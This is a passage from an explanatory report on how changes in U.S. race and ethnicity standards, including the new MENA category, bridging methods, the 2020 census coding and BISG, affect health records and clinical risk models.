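Blank entries are easier to count than wrong ones because counting them doesn't require contacting patients. The New York system, with 57.9 percent blank, seems to be an extreme case. In two large American databases that Tsalidis and colleagues mention, about a quarter of the records had "Unknown" or "Declined to Answer" in place of a race or ethnicity.

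One cause is that many clerks and administrators dislike asking about race because patients may find the question intrusive or offensive, according to Tsalidis and colleagues. In one study they cite, 28 percent of respondents were uncomfortable giving this information to a clerk or administrator. Asking is harder still in emergencies and intensive care, where many patients can't answer.

These causes are often impossible to tell apart afterwards. In a comment on ONC's *Ethnicity* page, Washington State's health department pointed out that the CDC's list of ethnicity values had only two options, Hispanic and not Hispanic. It asked for codes for patients who decline to answer and for those whose ethnicity is unknown. Without these codes, a record doesn't show whether the patient declined to answer or the clerk never asked.

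Krobath, Wilson and colleagues (2025) show in *Nonrandom Missingness in Child Race and Ethnicity Records* that blank race and ethnicity fields can be far from random. Random blanks would do limited harm, because a researcher could drop the incomplete records and still have a smaller group with the same makeup. Krobath and colleagues pooled eight studies of children's health, conducted in six states between 1999 and 2018, with 8,087 children in all. When asked for their child's race and ethnicity, 93 percent of parents gave an answer.

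Six of the eight studies used a single question for race and Hispanic ethnicity. The other two, both in Massachusetts, used separate questions, as most health record systems still do. Of the 1,431 children in these two studies, 735 were Hispanic. Race was missing for 491 of the Hispanic children (66.8 percent) because the parent had skipped the race question or ticked "other race".

If a researcher drops those 491 children and everyone else's record is complete, Hispanic children fall from 51 to 26 percent of the sample. The Hispanic children who remain may also be unusual, since their parents found a race on the list that suited them.

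Part of this gap arises because Krobath and colleagues counted "other race" as missing. The gap still matches the Census Bureau's finding that many Hispanic people skip the separate race question or pick Some Other Race. These figures come from research surveys, and a hospital's rate could be higher or lower depending on how its staff ask. But hospital software uses the same two-question format that causes the gap, so training registration staff better would not remove it.

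Krobath and colleagues recovered some information from what parents had written by hand. For example, they counted a child as Black if the parent had written "Haitian". They moved 303 children to a different category this way, about 4 percent of those with an answer, and 117 of the 303 went into the Black category. Some answers, such as "Brazilian", "Muslim" and "American", fit no federal category. Such corrections require the written answers, which a file with one numeric race code does not contain.

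Other parts of a health record can also be missing more often for some races than for others. In the Epic Cosmos study, 31.5 percent of White patients had an answer on file about whether they worried about running out of food, compared with 25.4 percent of Asian patients, after adjustment for age and sex. A researcher comparing food insecurity between the two groups therefore has less complete data on Asian patients, even when race is recorded correctly.

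### Why a longer list does not correct a guess

Studies have repeatedly found that clerks decide a patient's race from a last name or appearance, according to Tsalidis and colleagues. Hudson and colleagues report that in places with loose rules for collecting the data, clerks who judged by sight or asked in their own words undercounted some groups and overcounted others. They also recorded patients as "other" more often than clerks in places with a standard procedure.

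Adding a MENA category gives a clerk who guesses a patient's race one more option but no more information about the patient. With or without the category, the clerk will record a Lebanese patient as White if they take the patient for Italian.

Guesses do particular damage to small groups. Take the earlier example of a health system with 100,000 patients, of whom 2,000 are MENA and the rest White. Suppose its clerks identify MENA patients as accurately as Klinger's records identified Black patients, which is probably generous:

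| | Actual MENA patients | Other patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as MENA | 1,418 | 1,176 | 2,594 |
| Recorded as White | 582 | 96,824 | 97,406 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The clerks wrongly record only 1.2 percent of non-MENA patients as MENA, but there are so many non-MENA patients that those errors make up 45 percent of the recorded MENA group. The total looks reassuring because the system records more MENA patients than it has.

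The errors also make the difference in disease rates look much smaller. If the clerks' mistakes are unrelated to who is ill, the earlier example's rates of 16 percent for MENA patients and 10 percent for White patients would appear in the records as 13.3 and 10.0 percent. The gap would shrink from 6 percentage points to about 3, and a manager would underestimate the problem that the new category was supposed to reveal.

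An analyst usually can't remove the guesses afterwards, because a guess and a self-report produce the same code. USCDI has general items for the author of an entry and the author's role, such as patient or family member. But if a clerk enters the data, the clerk is the author whether the patient gave the answer or the clerk assumed it. Most proposals for better data therefore try to get the answer from the patient.

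### Errors from the change itself

Replacing the form may make the records less accurate for a while. Hudson and colleagues write that changes in how an organization measures race can threaten any comparison over time, as can real changes in how people identify. Their argument is about research design, and they don't estimate how large the effect would be in a hospital. Still, a new form could plausibly make records less accurate in several ways.

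Staff may learn the new categories before their software has them. WHA, a hospital association, has a sheet with OMB's 2024 definitions, in which "Lebanese" is the first example of MENA. A clerk who has studied it will still have to choose a race from the 1997 list if the hospital hasn't updated its system. When a patient answers only "Hispanic", the clerk can leave the race field empty or guess, and two clerks in the same hospital might well do different things.

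Old entries will also remain in the records long after the form changes. Suppose 1,600 of the health system's 2,000 MENA patients would tick the new box, but the system asks patients only at their next visit, and 30 percent of them come in each year. After one year, the records will show 480 MENA patients, and another 1,120 will still be listed as White. The recorded MENA group will keep growing for years as more of these patients return, and that growth could be mistaken for immigration.

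Patients who visit most often will tend to get the new code first, and they are likely to be sicker than the rest. Early figures would then exaggerate the health problems of MENA patients, whereas the clerks' guesses understate them. The two errors could partly cancel out, but nobody could rely on that or tell from the records how much they had.

Exchanging records between hospitals can also introduce errors. If a patient ticks MENA at one hospital and then visits a second that has only the 1997 categories, the second may record her as White and later send that entry back. Whether the first hospital's record still lists her as MENA depends on how its software handles conflicting entries.

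Developers who want to prevent this have to work with standards that are changing at different speeds. One commenter on ONC's page complained that USCDI and US Core gave conflicting guidance and asked for both to follow OMB's revision. X12, which sets formats for electronic business documents such as insurance claims, has since moved ahead of them by adding all seven of the 2024 categories to its code list, *Race and Ethnicity Categories* (2026), effective August 1, 2026. A hospital that uses both X12 and US Core could send the same Lebanese patient's race as MENA in an X12 document and as White in a US Core record.

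## Combining data collected under different standards

A hospital that adopts the 2024 question will still have years of records in the 1997 categories, and a researcher who pools records from several hospitals will probably have both kinds. Two sets of records are comparable if a person who describes themselves the same way would be in the same category in both. OMB lists comparability across federal datasets as a goal of SPD 15, but each revision makes the datasets less comparable until every agency has switched.

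Analysts have two main ways to make data collected under different standards comparable. A crosswalk is a table that assigns each code in one classification to a code in another, like AHRQ's conversion table for the states' hospital codes. It requires only the two code lists. Bridging statistically estimates how people recorded under one standard would have been recorded under another, which requires data on how people answer both versions of the question.

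### Merging and splitting categories

Converting the seven categories of 2024 into the older ones is mostly a matter of looking up codes:

| Answer on the 2024 form | Race under the 1997 standard | Ethnicity under the 1997 standard |
|---|---|---|
| White | White | Not Hispanic |
| MENA | White | Not Hispanic |
| White and MENA | White | Not Hispanic |
| Black and Hispanic | Black | Hispanic |
| Hispanic only | No matching code | Hispanic |

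The conversion gives the same code to patients who ticked White, MENA or both. Suppose a file contains 970 patients who ticked White, 20 who ticked MENA and 10 who ticked both. After the conversion, it contains 1,000 White patients, and nothing in the race field distinguishes them. A rule that uses only the code has to treat all 1,000 alike, so it can move either everyone or nobody to MENA. To do better, an analyst needs another fact about each patient, such as a detailed code for Lebanese.

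*Information Loss in Harmonizing Granular Race and Ethnicity Data* (Wang, Grossetta Nardini and colleagues, 2020) measured how much detail merging data removes in a population with many mixed backgrounds, using a study of adults over 40 in Barbados, Puerto Rico, Trinidad and Tobago, and the US Virgin Islands. The study's questionnaire allowed 256 different answers and included boxes such as "Caribbean", "East Indian" and "Puerto Rican or Boricua". Of the 1,211 participants, 216 ticked two or more boxes and 122 ticked only "mixed or multiracial".

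When the researchers converted the answers to OMB's categories, they put all 338 of these people, or 27.9 percent of the sample, into "more than one race". A person who was Black and Asian then had the same code as one who was White and Hispanic. Another 117 people had ticked only "Caribbean", which has no equivalent on OMB's list.

The researchers' conversion rule seems to have caused part of this loss. Under the 1997 standard, a person who is Black and Hispanic has one race and one ethnicity, so they don't belong in "more than one race". A conversion that used both fields would have kept such people out of that category. It could not have recovered the backgrounds of the 122 people who ticked only "mixed or multiracial", because they never specified them. Wang and colleagues want research funders to adopt a standard that specifies how to classify people who give several answers, so that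 any details lost are the same across studies.

### Bridging as a table of probabilities

A crosswalk gives one new code for each old code. Bridging gives a probability for each possible new code, which statisticians write as

P(new category | old category, other facts).

To estimate the size of a new category, an analyst uses the probability that a person would be in it, given their old category and whatever else the record contains, such as age or county. The analyst groups records that share these characteristics, multiplies the number of records in each group by that group's probability, and adds up the results.

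The table gives invented probabilities for patients with the old code White:

| Patient's county | White only | MENA only | White and MENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few MENA residents | 0.990 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Many MENA residents | 0.850 | 0.120 | 0.030 |

A health system with 10,000 White patients in each county would estimate that 70 in the first and 1,200 in the second would tick only MENA. If the table left out county and used the average probability, the estimate would be 635 in each. The total would still be right, but the figure would be far too high for the first county and far too low for the second.

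The method assumes that, among people with the same old code and the same other facts, the probability of each new answer is the same for the people who supplied the probabilities and the people in the file. The two populations can differ in age or geography if the table includes those, but not in a relevant characteristic that it leaves out.

For MENA patients, one such omission is likely to be how many generations a family has lived in the country. In the experiment by Maghbouleh and colleagues, immigrants' children ticked only MENA about four times as often as people with a US-born parent. Probabilities estimated in a city of recent immigrants would therefore overestimate the size of the MENA group in a town whose Lebanese families arrived a century ago.

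Bridging also estimates the sizes of groups without identifying their members, which matters for anyone training a model. In the earlier health system, 2,000 of the 100,000 patients recorded as White are MENA. The disease rate is 16 percent among the MENA patients and 10.12 percent among all 100,000. If an analyst knows that 2 percent of the patients are MENA and relabels 2,000 records at random, the new group will be exactly the right size. But its disease rate will be about 10.12 percent, because a random sample resembles the whole population it was drawn from. The analyst would wrongly conclude that MENA patients have no higher risk.

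Adding facts such as county or surname to the table would recover some of the difference. Recovering all of it would generally require the table to include how the disease relates to being MENA, which is what the analyst wanted to find out.

### When deaths and population use different categories

Bridging was first used for death rates, because the deaths and the population come from different sources. Suppose a county has 100,000 White residents, and 1,000 of them die in a year. A new population count then classifies 5,000 of those residents as MENA instead, but the county's death certificates keep the old categories. The 1,000 deaths are now divided by 95,000 residents, so the White death rate rises from 1,000 to about 1,053 per 100,000. The MENA death rate is zero, because the certificates record no MENA deaths.

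Nobody's health has changed. If 50 of the 1,000 people who died were MENA, the two groups actually have the same death rate, but only matching categories show it:

| Population count | Death certificates | White deaths per 100,000 | MENA deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old categories | Old categories | 1,000 | No category |
| New categories | Old categories | 1,053 | 0 |
| Old categories | New categories | 950 | Cannot be calculated |
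| New categories | New categories | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Most people would notice that a death rate of zero is a mistake, but a partial change in recording is more dangerous because the resulting rates look plausible. If funeral directors record 20 of the 50 MENA deaths as MENA and the other 30 as White, the MENA rate is 400 per 100,000 and the White rate is about 1,032. A researcher could easily mistake the difference for a MENA health advantage and look for its cause in diet or family life.

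The simplest solution is to merge the MENA residents back into the White population until the certificates change. That restores a correct rate for the old White category but leaves no MENA rate. A hospital that calculates readmission rates entirely from its own records avoids the mismatch in categories, since it counts each patient and their readmission under the same code. The mismatch can still arise when the hospital compares its patients with census figures, for example to find which local groups it isn't reaching.

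### The bridge built after 1997

The 2000 census let people report several races, but most states' birth and death records still allowed only one. Federal agencies had until 2003 to adopt the 1997 standard, and states didn't have to adopt it for these records. The National Center for Health Statistics therefore needed to know how many people who reported several races would have chosen each race if they could report only one.

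*Managing an Identity Crisis* (2008), a National Center for Education Statistics guide for schools, lists nine methods that OMB studied in 2000 for assigning people who named more than one race to single-race categories. Some methods assign the whole person to one race, such as the smallest or the largest group they named. A Black and White person would count as Black under the first rule and White under the second. Other methods count the person as a fraction of each race, using either equal fractions or fractions taken from a survey.

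The center chose a refined version of the survey method, which Parker, Schenker and colleagues describe in *Bridging Between Two Standards for Collecting Information on Race and Ethnicity* (2004). The center's National Health Interview Survey had long asked people who gave several races which one best represented them. From 1997 to 2000, 4,898 people gave several races, and 3,956 of them also named a single race that the center could use.

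For each of the six largest combinations, the statisticians used these answers to fit a logistic regression, a formula that converts facts about a person into a probability. The facts were age, sex, Hispanic origin, region, how urban the person's county was and the county's racial makeup. They then applied the formulas to the 2000 census. The table gives the survey answers and the resulting split for four combinations, in percent:

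| Races reported (first and second) | Chose the first | Chose the second | Named neither | Bridged to the first | Bridged to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian and White | 21.2 | 74.0 | 4.8 | 22.4 | 77.6 |
| American Indian and Black | 13.3 | 78.7 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 84.1 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander and White | 39.6 | 41.2 | 19.2 | 40.9 | 59.1 |
| Black and White | 45.4 | 26.9 | 27.7 | 62.9 | 37.1 |

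More than a quarter of respondents who reported being both Black and White did not name either one when the interviewer asked for their "best" race. The models left these people out, so the method assumes that they would have split between the two races as those who answered did. It also assumes that people's answers to this follow-up question resemble their answers on a form that allows only one race. Parker and colleagues state this second assumption but could not test it with this survey.

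The share of people reporting both Black and White whom the models assigned to White ranged from nearly zero in some states to more than half in others. A single national fraction would have hidden this variation, as in the example of the two counties.

#### How much the method mattered

Nobody knew the true death rates, so the statisticians couldn't measure the error directly. Instead, they calculated the rates for 2000 with three different bridging methods. If the methods disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. The rates below are deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age:

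| Group | Regression models | Fixed survey fractions | Equal fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian | 697.9 | 673.1 | 569.3 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 505.5 | 504.8 | 504.3 |
| Black | 1,121.7 | 1,121.9 | 1,126.1 |
| White | 849.9 | 850.0 | 850.7 |

The choice of method hardly mattered for three of the groups, but for American Indians, equal fractions produced a death rate 18 percent lower than the regression models did. Many people had reported being both American Indian and White, and only about a fifth of those in the survey chose American Indian as their single race. Counting half of them as American Indian adds many people to a small population without adding any deaths.

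The American Indian death rate is 152 points below the White rate with the regression models and 281 points below with equal fractions. Both gaps are probably misleading, because funeral directors' errors lower the American Indian rate under any method. Bridging can't correct those errors, and Parker and colleagues warn that it could make existing biases worse.

Estimates were also less reliable for small combinations of races, which had too few survey respondents for separate models, so the center used one combined model for all of them. The combination of American Indian, Asian or Pacific Islander, and White had only 70 respondents. Of those who named a single race, 60 percent chose Asian or Pacific Islander, but the combined model assigned only 8.7 percent of this group in the census to that category. The survey figure is uncertain because the sample was so small, but such a wide gap suggests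 that the model fitted this group poorly. The error had little effect on national totals but could have mattered in places such as Hawaii, where such combinations are more common.

The National Center for Health Statistics meant the bridge to be temporary, but it lasted about two decades. According to the center's *U.S. Census Populations With Bridged Race Categories*, the bridged estimates converted the 31 possible combinations of the five races into the four races in the 1977 standard. The center released the last regular set in September 2021, 18 years after the federal deadline, and planned to end the series with revised estimates for 2010 to 2019, due in 2023. The states' slow progress suggests that researchers may need a bridge to the 2024 standard long after September 2029.

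### The multiracial jump in the 2020 census

The Census Bureau counted 9.0 million multiracial people in 2010 (2.9 percent of the population) and 33.8 million in 2020 (10.2 percent). Both censuses used the 1997 standard, so a researcher who checked only the standard would have assumed the two figures were comparable. *The Multiracial Complication* (Starr and Pao, 2024) argues that most of the increase came from changes in how the bureau designed the question and coded the answers.

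In 2020 the bureau for the first time asked people who ticked White or Black to write in their origins as well. An algorithm then compared up to six origins with the boxes the person had ticked. If an origin did not belong to a ticked race on the bureau's list, the algorithm added another race:

| Box ticked | Origins written in | Recorded race |
|---|---|---|
| White | Argentine | White and Some Other Race |
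| Black | Dominican | Black and Some Other Race |
| White | South African | White and Black |
| White | English, German and Cherokee | White and American Indian |

Everyone in this table ticked one box and became multiracial.

The bureau never published the totals that its old procedures would have produced, and it hasn't released the full answers that would let others calculate them. Starr and Pao therefore rely on indirect evidence. The American Community Survey, still using the old methods, put the multiracial share at 3.4 percent in 2019, and the real share seems unlikely to have tripled in a year. Between the two censuses, the multiracial count also rose most among people aged 65 or over, by almost 700 percent. A rise in mixed births or a change in how people see themselves should have produced the largest increase among the young.

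Hispanic people account for about 70 percent of the increase in the multiracial population. The number of Hispanic people whom the bureau classified as multiracial rose from 3.0 million to 20.3 million. Starr and Pao also compared the 2019 American Community Survey with the 2021 survey, which used the new methods. Between the two surveys, the number of Hispanic people recorded as White alone fell by about two thirds, and the number recorded as White and Some Other Race grew roughly eightfold.

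This is convincing evidence that the methods caused most of the jump, but it can't separate the effect of the write-in space from that of the algorithm. Some people who ticked White and wrote "Cherokee" may have wanted to report both, and the old form gave them less opportunity to do so within the White answer. The bureau defended the changes as a better reflection of the "complex details" of how people identify. Starr and Pao reply that an origin is a fact about someone's family and need not be part of their identity, and that a country isn't a race. A White immigrant from South Africa whom an algorithm records as White and Black is a good example in their favor.

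The Census Bureau published a crosswalk between its 2010 and 2020 race codes, but it only matches codes and can't show that the same answer now leads to a different code. Suppose 3 percent of the patients in a hospital file are multiracial, and a developer weights the file to match the 2020 census figure of 10.2 percent. Each multiracial patient then gets a weight of 3.4. If the hospital recorded only the boxes its patients ticked, most of that correction is spurious, and the model gives too much weight to a small set of patients who may have little in common with the people the 2020 census newly counted as multiracial.

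### The tools for the 2024 standard

Members of the public asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for help combining old and new data, and the federal Working Group published a first set of tools. The tools listed in *Census Bureau Updates on Race/Ethnicity* (Jones, Marks and colleagues, 2024) include a methods report and files of bridging factors in both directions, with programs in Python and SAS. On its website, OMB calls them an "initial, basic bridging program" and lets agencies use their own data instead. In its 2024 notice, OMB also withdrew the 2000 guidance that described earlier bridging methods.

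Most categories have a direct equivalent, so the tools copy them. The main exception on the way back to 1997 is the person who ticks only Hispanic. Spence (2024), in *Implementation of the Updated Race/Ethnicity Standards*, a Census Bureau presentation, gives the factors for dividing this group:

| Race under the 1997 standard | Factor | Out of 1,000 people who tick only Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.767 | 767 |
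| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.093 | 93 |
| Black or African American | 0.061 | 61 |
| Two or more races | 0.060 | 60 |
| Asian | 0.014 | 14 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.004 | 4 |

The factors come from how Hispanic people answered the separate race question in the 2020 census. The factor for White, 0.767, is much higher than the share in the published census results, in which only about one in five Hispanic people were White alone. The table has no row for Some Other Race, which the 1997 minimum categories don't include, so the bureau presumably removed or reassigned those answers. The factor therefore does not mean that three quarters of the people who tick only Hispanic think of themselves as White.

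Spence says the factors show how "the Hispanic population" reported its race, but the tools apply them to people who tick only Hispanic. Many Afro-Latinos will tick both Hispanic and Black on the new form, so they won't need bridging. Those who tick only Hispanic should therefore be less likely to call themselves Black than Hispanic people in general. If the factors describe the whole Hispanic population, applying them to this group would overestimate the number of Black Hispanic people.

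The tools follow the 1997 definition and classify all MENA respondents as White. This is reasonable for official totals, but it doesn't quite match how people answered the old forms. In the Census Bureau's 2015 test, about 15 percent of those who gave a MENA answer on a form without a MENA box gave it somewhere other than under White.

To convert data from the 1997 standard to the 2024 standard, the tools have to split the White category into White alone, MENA alone, and both. The bureau estimated the shares from the origins that people wrote in on the 2020census. This assumes that a person who wrote "Lebanese" under White would tick a MENA box. Starr and Pao criticize the same inference from origin to identity. In the 2015 test, only about 80 percent of people with a MENA answer used the MENA box when the form had one. The conversion factors may therefore overestimate the new category, although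 people who wrote nothing about their origins would have the opposite effect.

#### Better factors and missing data

The first set of factors is national. In late 2024 the bureau planned a second phase with separate factors for states and counties, which would address the two-county problem in the earlier example. It also planned to link people who had answered the single question with a MENA box in 2015 to their 2020 census records. This would be a much better test than comparing totals, because it would show how the same person answers both forms. However, the answers are five years apart, and some people will have changed theirs for reasons unrelated to the form.

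OMB expects more robust methods once agencies have collected more data under the 2024 standard, but the largest planned source of such data, the American Community Survey, has gone back to the 1997 questions. The U.S. Census Bureau had hoped to publish population estimates in the new categories as early as summer 2026. Its estimates for 2025 still use the 1997 categories for race.

In the meantime, the 2020 write-in answers can provide local detail. Redistricting Data Hub's *Reports on Middle Eastern and North African (MENA) Populations* gives counts of MENA groups by county and town. A hospital could use them to estimate how many of its White patients might tick MENA, but not to identify which ones. The same caution about treating origins as identities applies here.

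The way agencies process write-in answers could cause new breaks in the data even after everyone has switched to the 2024 standard. Suppose a woman ticks only White on both the census and a hospital form, and writes "Argentine" in the census's write-in space, which the hospital form lacks. If the Census Bureau recodes her as White and Hispanic, she will be in different categories in the two datasets, even though both follow the standard. OMB requires agencies to code write-ins in ways that keep the two kinds of form as comparable as possible, but it lists how to do this as a topic for future research.

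The rule for counting multiple answers also affects combined data. Judging by the 2015 test, an agency using the new form would count about 30 percent of Hispanic people as multiracial if it treated Hispanic as its own category, but only 5.5 percent if it counted only the older race categories.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Bridging requires an old race code. For records without one, such as many insurance files, analysts often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed. It uses a person's surname and where they live to estimate the probability that they belong to each group.

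BISG starts with a Census Bureau table of common surnames, which lists the share of people with each name who belong to each racial or ethnic group. It then adjusts these shares with census counts for the person's neighborhood:

P(group | surname, neighborhood) = P(group | surname) × P(neighborhood | group) ÷ the sum of the same product for all groups.

The second term on the right is the share of a group's members nationwide who live in that neighborhood. The table works through an invented patient:

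| Group | People with this surname | Group members living in this neighborhood | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 | 16% |
| Black | 30% | 10 in 100,000 | 3.0 | 79% |
| All others | 10% | 2 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 5% |

The products add up to 3.8, and each group's probability is its product divided by that sum. The patient is probably White based on surname alone but probably Black after the adjustment, because Black Americans are ten times as likely as White Americans to live in this neighborhood. The formula assumes that within a group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live.

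An analyst who turns the resulting probability into a label discards information. Among 100 patients like this one, adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of 79 Black patients, which is correct if the probabilities are accurate. Labeling each patient with the most likely group gives an estimate of 100 Black patients. Using such estimates to compare a model's errors across groups raises further problems.

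MENA is particularly hard for BISG to estimate because the standard surname table doesn't include it. The table's categories are Hispanic, White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian, and two or more races. It counts most people named Haddad as White, so BISG will usually estimate that a Lebanese patient with that name is White. That may be correct under the 1997 standard, but it doesn't help identify MENA patients.

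A separate list of Middle Eastern surnames would be a poor guide to who belongs in this category. Ali and Khan are common among South Asian Muslims, and Ali is also common among Somalis. A Lebanese Christian family may be called Thomas or George. A list based on immigrants' names would also work less well for families who changed the spelling on arrival and for women who took a husband's name.

Addresses help identify MENA people only where they live close together. In a suburb where they make up 1 percent of residents, an address is almost no help. Commonly used neighborhood tables count MENA people as White, and the MENA counts from Redistricting Data Hub cover towns and counties, which are often too large to distinguish one neighborhood from the next. The formula also assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people in the same category. This assumption fails for the White category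 as a whole, since White people named Haddad are far more likely than other White people to live in a Lebanese neighborhood.

BISG also takes both of its tables from the census, so a coding change like the one in 2020 affects its estimates. The effect is smaller than one would expect from the headline figures, because BISG puts Hispanic people of every race in one group. But the bureau also recoded non-Hispanic people, and the number recorded as both White and American Indian rose by 2.3 million between 2010 and 2020. As a result, a surname table from 2010 and neighborhood counts from 2020 define the smaller groups differently. If the 2030 census drops the race question, as the administration has proposed, analysts will have to keep using older tables or build new ones from surveys too small to cover most surnames and neighborhoods.

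## Models that use race as an input

Risk models calculate with numbers, so a developer who wants to use race as an input has to convert it into numbers first, which ties the model to one list of categories. If a hospital later switches to the 2024 standard, a patient's estimated risk can change without any change in the patient.

### How a race field becomes numbers

The usual way to give a model race as an input is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 for patients in the category and a 0 for everyone else. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) used it in a model that predicts whether a Boston hospital will admit an emergency patient. Besides the text of the patient's complaint, the model had 13 columns without race and 18 with it. The five extra columns were White, Black,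 Hispanic, Asian and Other.

The hospital's records had 33 different race entries. The researchers kept only the first word of each and put any entry outside the four named groups in Other. If the hospital added "Middle Eastern or North African" to its list, a Lebanese patient recorded that way would go in Other, whereas an old entry of "White" would have put her in the White column.

A developer who follows the 1997 standard needs five yes-or-no columns for race and one for Hispanic ethnicity. Under the 2024 standard, the developer needs seven columns for race and ethnicity combined. With either standard, developers usually add a column for patients whose answer is unknown. Under the 2024 standard, a Lebanese patient is marked in the Middle Eastern or North African column instead of the White column, and a patient who ticks only Hispanic is no longer marked as unknown race.

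Regression models usually drop one column, often the one for the largest group, and use that group as the baseline. Every other column has a coefficient, a number the model adds to a patient's score if the column contains a 1. When White is the baseline, each coefficient measures how a group differs from the patients recorded as White in the training data.

Large language models don't need a race column, because a user can write the patient's race in the prompt. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested several models this way on dental X-rays. Their diagnoses, treatment plans and referrals changed about equally often whichever race the prompt named. The clearest difference was in GPT-5.4's advice on further imaging, which changed for 2.4 percent of Black patients and at most 1.3 percent of patients in any other group. A language model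 can also process the word "Lebanese" without an updated code list, but its response depends on how its training texts use the word.

### A Lebanese patient's risk after re-coding

Suppose a regression model treats White as the baseline and adds 0.4 to the log-odds of patients whose race is "other or unknown". Log-odds are another way to write a risk p:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

The model estimates the Lebanese patient's risk at 10 percent when her record lists her as White. The hospital then adopts the 2024 question, and her code changes to MENA. The model has no MENA column, so the software counts her as "other or unknown".

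| | Coded White | Coded MENA |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds from age, diagnosis and so on | −2.197 | −2.197 |
| Added for race | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | −2.197 | −1.797 |
| Estimated risk | 10.0% | 14.2% |

The patient's predicted risk has risen from 10 percent to 14.2 percent, so a hospital that calls every patient above 12 percent would now call her. For 2,000 patients like her, the model would predict 284 cases instead of 200.

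The model learned the 0.4 from patients with no usable race on file, some of whom may have arrived too ill to answer, so it does not reflect any risk associated with being Lebanese. If MENA patients do have a higher risk, the new estimate could be closer to the truth, but only by accident. A model that subtracted 0.4 for the same code would have lowered her estimated risk to 6.9 percent.

### Three ways the new standard can affect a model

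Her estimate changed because the model had no column for her code. A model can also give wrong estimates because a code it was trained on now covers different people, or because the share of patients with each code has changed.

#### A code missing from the training data

When software receives an unknown code, it can stop with an error, use a catch-all category as in the example, or put a 0 in every race column. If every column is 0, a model that has White as its baseline treats the patient as White. The Lebanese patient's figure would stay at 10 percent, but the model would also treat patients from any other unrecognized group as White. Stopping with an error is inconvenient, but it at least alerts the hospital to the problem.

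*Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (Shah, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used British data to train models that predict how much air a healthy adult can breathe out, then tested them on 3,367 Americans. The British data had no Hispanic category, so the study classed Hispanic Americans as "Other". Adding race to a model based on age, sex and height raised the average error for Hispanic Americans by 22 percent, from 0.38 liters to about 0.46. In versions with further variables, the increase ranged from 4 to 36 percent.

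#### A code with a new meaning

The same models' code for Asian didn't transfer well either. Adding race to the height-based model cut the error for Asian people by 48 percent in the British data but raised it by 2 percent in the American data. In a model with more variables, adding race raised the American error by 19 percent. In Britain, "Asian" usually refers to people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi descent, while the American category also includes many people of Chinese, Filipino and Vietnamese descent. Shah and colleagues cite inconsistent categories as one likely reason for the different results, along with other differences between the two populations.

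The White category will change in the same way once MENA patients are no longer counted in it. Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification*, show how to use the disease rate in an old category to calculate the range of possible rates in a new one. In the health system described earlier, 10,120 of 100,000 patients recorded as White have a disease. Suppose the developer also knows that 2,000 of the 100,000 are MENA, but not how many of those 2,000 have the disease. If none of them do, the rate among the other 98,000 is 10.3 percent. If all of them do, it is 8.3 percent. The old rate is therefore a decent guide for patients who remain White, but it is consistent with any rate from 0 to 100 percent for MENA patients.

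Retraining the model on a mixture of old and new records only partly solves this. The White column would include Lebanese patients from before the switch but leave out most of those from after it. The MENA column would contain only recent records, so if the hospital introduced a better treatment at about the same time, the MENA coefficient could reflect some of that treatment's benefit.

#### A different share of patients in each code

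Even if every code keeps its meaning, a different mix of patients can change what a model learns. Licoppe and colleagues tested this by duplicating random records from the smaller groups until each group was as large as the White one. They trained a model with race and one without it on both the original and the balanced data. The table shows how much adding race changed the average estimated chance of admission, in percentage points:

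| Group | Actually admitted | Change, original data | Change, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Black | 28.6% | −3.1 | −1.5 |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | −5.0 | −3.0 |
| Asian | 31.1% | −1.2 | +0.5 |
| Other | 30.4% | −1.0 | +0.2 |

In the balanced data, the effect of including race changed direction for Asian patients and those coded as Other, although nobody's record had changed. A likely reason is that a model without race pulls everyone's estimates toward the overall average. White patients kept that average high in the original data, where they made up 58.5 percent of patients. They made up only a fifth of the balanced data, so the average fell. A new form that moves many patients from one code to another could shift a retrained model's estimates in the same way.

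### Tests of a change in race codes

No published study seems to have run the same clinical model on the same patients under both the 1997 and 2024 codes. The closest evidence comes from a survey of how people answer the two forms and from a risk calculator that researchers adapted to another country.

In October 2025, Venkataramani and colleagues asked the 2024 question of 955 YouGov panel members who had answered the older questions at least three months earlier. After the researchers converted both sets of answers to comparable groups, 12 percent of people were in a different group than before. Some would probably have changed their answer even if the question had stayed the same, and the survey had no comparison group that answered the same form twice.

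The Hispanic group grew from 112 to 154 people, of whom 110 were in it both times. The survey also asked about diabetes, so the researchers could compare what the old data implied about the new group with its actual diabetes rate. Sixteen of the original 112 had diabetes. Only two people left the group, so at least 14 of those with diabetes stayed. The old data contain nothing on diabetes among the 44 newcomers. The rate in the new group could therefore be anywhere from 9 percent (14 of 154) to 39 percent (60 of 154).

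The actual rate was 13.6 percent, close to the old group's 14.3. The rate would reach the upper limit only if every newcomer had diabetes. The range is wide because the old data rule out so little, and a typical error would be much smaller. The survey also can't settle the question for MENA, because the researchers counted MENA answers under "Mixed/Other".

The Psychosis Metabolic Risk Calculator predicts which young people with psychosis will develop metabolic syndrome, a combination of problems such as obesity and high blood pressure. British researchers built it with three ethnic categories. In *Testing the Transportability of the Psychosis Metabolic Risk Calculator in Canada (Quebec)*, Brodeur, Corbeil and colleagues (2025) replaced these with six categories and tested the revised calculator on 559 patients.

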